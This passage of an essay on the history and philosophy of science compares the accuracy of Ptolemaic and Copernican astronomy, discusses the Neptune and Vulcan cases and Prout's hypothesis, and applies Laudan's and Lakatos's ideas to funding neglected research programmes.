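The surviving measurements are more favourable to Copernicus. Inference's *Ptolemy versus Copernicus* collects the comparisons that the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe made between 1564 and 1601. Copernicus was closer in 116 of 148 cases for the east–west positions (longitudes) of Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. Ptolemy was closer in 54 of 73 cases for the Sun, and in most of the north–south positions (latitudes). Across all 499 comparisons of position, Copernicus was closer in 248 and Ptolemy in 240, with 11 ties. Many of the comparisons came from nearby nights,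 so they aren't independent, but the total suggests that Copernicus's theory was about as accurate as Ptolemy's.

A funder in 1600 who insisted on seeing parallax would have had to wait until 1838. Astronomers decided much sooner, using partial checks. In 1609 Johannes Kepler replaced Copernicus's circles with ellipses, which made the theory far more accurate. In 1610 Galileo saw that Venus has phases like the Moon's, which contradicted Ptolemy's system but not Brahe's, in which the planets go round the Sun and the Sun goes round the Earth. Newton then showed in 1687 that a single law of gravity explained Kepler's ellipses.

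Those partial checks depended on Brahe's expensive observatory. Tao told Patel that the Danish government paid for it, that it took up an entire island, and that Brahe's data were ten times more precise than any before. Kepler had believed that the five regular solids, such as the cube, fitted exactly between the planets' orbits. He found from Brahe's data that this was wrong by about 10%, and later used the data to work out that the orbits are ellipses. The Danish government did well to pay for measurements that every theory had to match, even though the measurements could not settle the main question.

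### Where errors survive

Slow checking protects wrong ideas as well as right ones. In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory predicted. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unknown planet would have to be to cause this, and in 1846 observers found Neptune almost exactly there.

Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, as its oval orbit was turning by 43 arcseconds per century more than the known planets could explain. Astronomers suggested that another unseen planet, Vulcan, lay between Mercury and the Sun. But the Sun's glare would hide a planet that close most of the time, so failing to see it proved little. Patel lists other excuses a follower of Newton could have made, such as that the planet was too small for existing telescopes or hidden by dust. In 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity explained Mercury's orbit without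 an extra planet.

Neptune's discoverers needed a telescope and a position in the sky, and they had their answer the same year. Belief in Vulcan lasted for more than half a century, partly because Neptune's discovery had made the idea of another unseen planet so believable. This mistake wasted little more than observing time, but a medical theory protected in the same way could harm patients for decades.

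Excuses don't prove that a theory is wrong, however. In 1815 William Prout suggested that the atomic weights of all elements are whole numbers. Most measurements came close, but chlorine's was 35.5. Prout's supporters said that the samples must be impure, although no chemical reaction could remove the impurity. Nearly a century later, scientists discovered that chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom. About three-quarters have a weight close to 35 and the rest close to 37, which gives an average of 35.5. Prout's supporters had been roughly right that the samples were mixed, and chemical reactions couldn't separate the two kinds of atom because they react in the same way.

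A funder in 1870 would have struggled to tell these two cases apart. Both theories had early successes, an unresolved exception, and supporters who explained that exception by something nobody could observe. This is a serious objection to the neglectedness argument, because a hard-to-check problem is the better choice only if its chance of success is high enough.

### Which theories deserve pursuit

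Philosophers distinguish believing a theory from pursuing it, which means spending time and money to develop it. Larry Laudan argued in 1977 that pursuing a theory without accepting it can be rational if the theory is solving problems faster than its rivals.

Suppose an astronomer in 1600 thought Brahe's and Copernicus's systems equally likely before looking for stellar parallax. Brahe's system predicted none. The astronomer thought that if Copernicus was right, there was a 20% chance that the stars were too distant for parallax to be visible. Seeing none should then have lowered the probability of Copernicus's system to about 17%. The astronomer should have believed Brahe's system, which was now five times as likely. But if work on the two systems cost the same, Copernicus's was still the better one to pursue if success with it would be worth more than five times as much as success with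 Brahe's.

Testability is a reason to pursue a theory, because researchers can learn from a test whether to continue, and a cheap test leaves more money for whatever they do next. It isn't evidence that the theory is true. The claim that 8053 is divisible by 7, for example, is very easy to test but false. Testability becomes a reason for belief only after the theory has passed a test that it could have failed.

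Even then, a few successes may be luck. Tao described to Patel how the astronomer Johann Bode found a simple numerical pattern in the planets' distances from the Sun. Uranus fitted the pattern when astronomers discovered it, and so did Ceres, which filled a gap in the pattern between Mars and Jupiter. But Neptune turned out to be far from where the pattern put it, and the earlier matches were a fluke. Kepler's law relating a planet's distance to the length of its year also rested on only six planets, but it was right, and Newton's theory later explained why.

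The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed judging a series of theories, which he called a research programme, by its record over time. A programme is progressing if its changes lead to new predictions that come true, and degenerating if they only explain away failures. Patel uses this distinction but thinks it almost impossible to know in advance which programmes will progress. He concludes that science should pursue all of them at once, with some stubborn people continuing to work on unpopular ones for decades.

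Supporting neglected programmes is affordable when they need only people. One theorist at $150,000 a year for 30 years costs $4.5 million, so supporting one in each of ten programmes would cost $45 million, well under 1% of the price of the Future Circular Collider. It isn't affordable if each programme needs its own collider or large clinical trial. Lakatos was stricter about money than Patel. He thought scientists could reasonably stay with a degenerating programme, but that research foundations should refuse to fund it. A funder can accept part of both views by paying a few people to develop an idea that can't yet be tested, and paying for a large instrument only once the idea makes a prediction that the instrument could refute.
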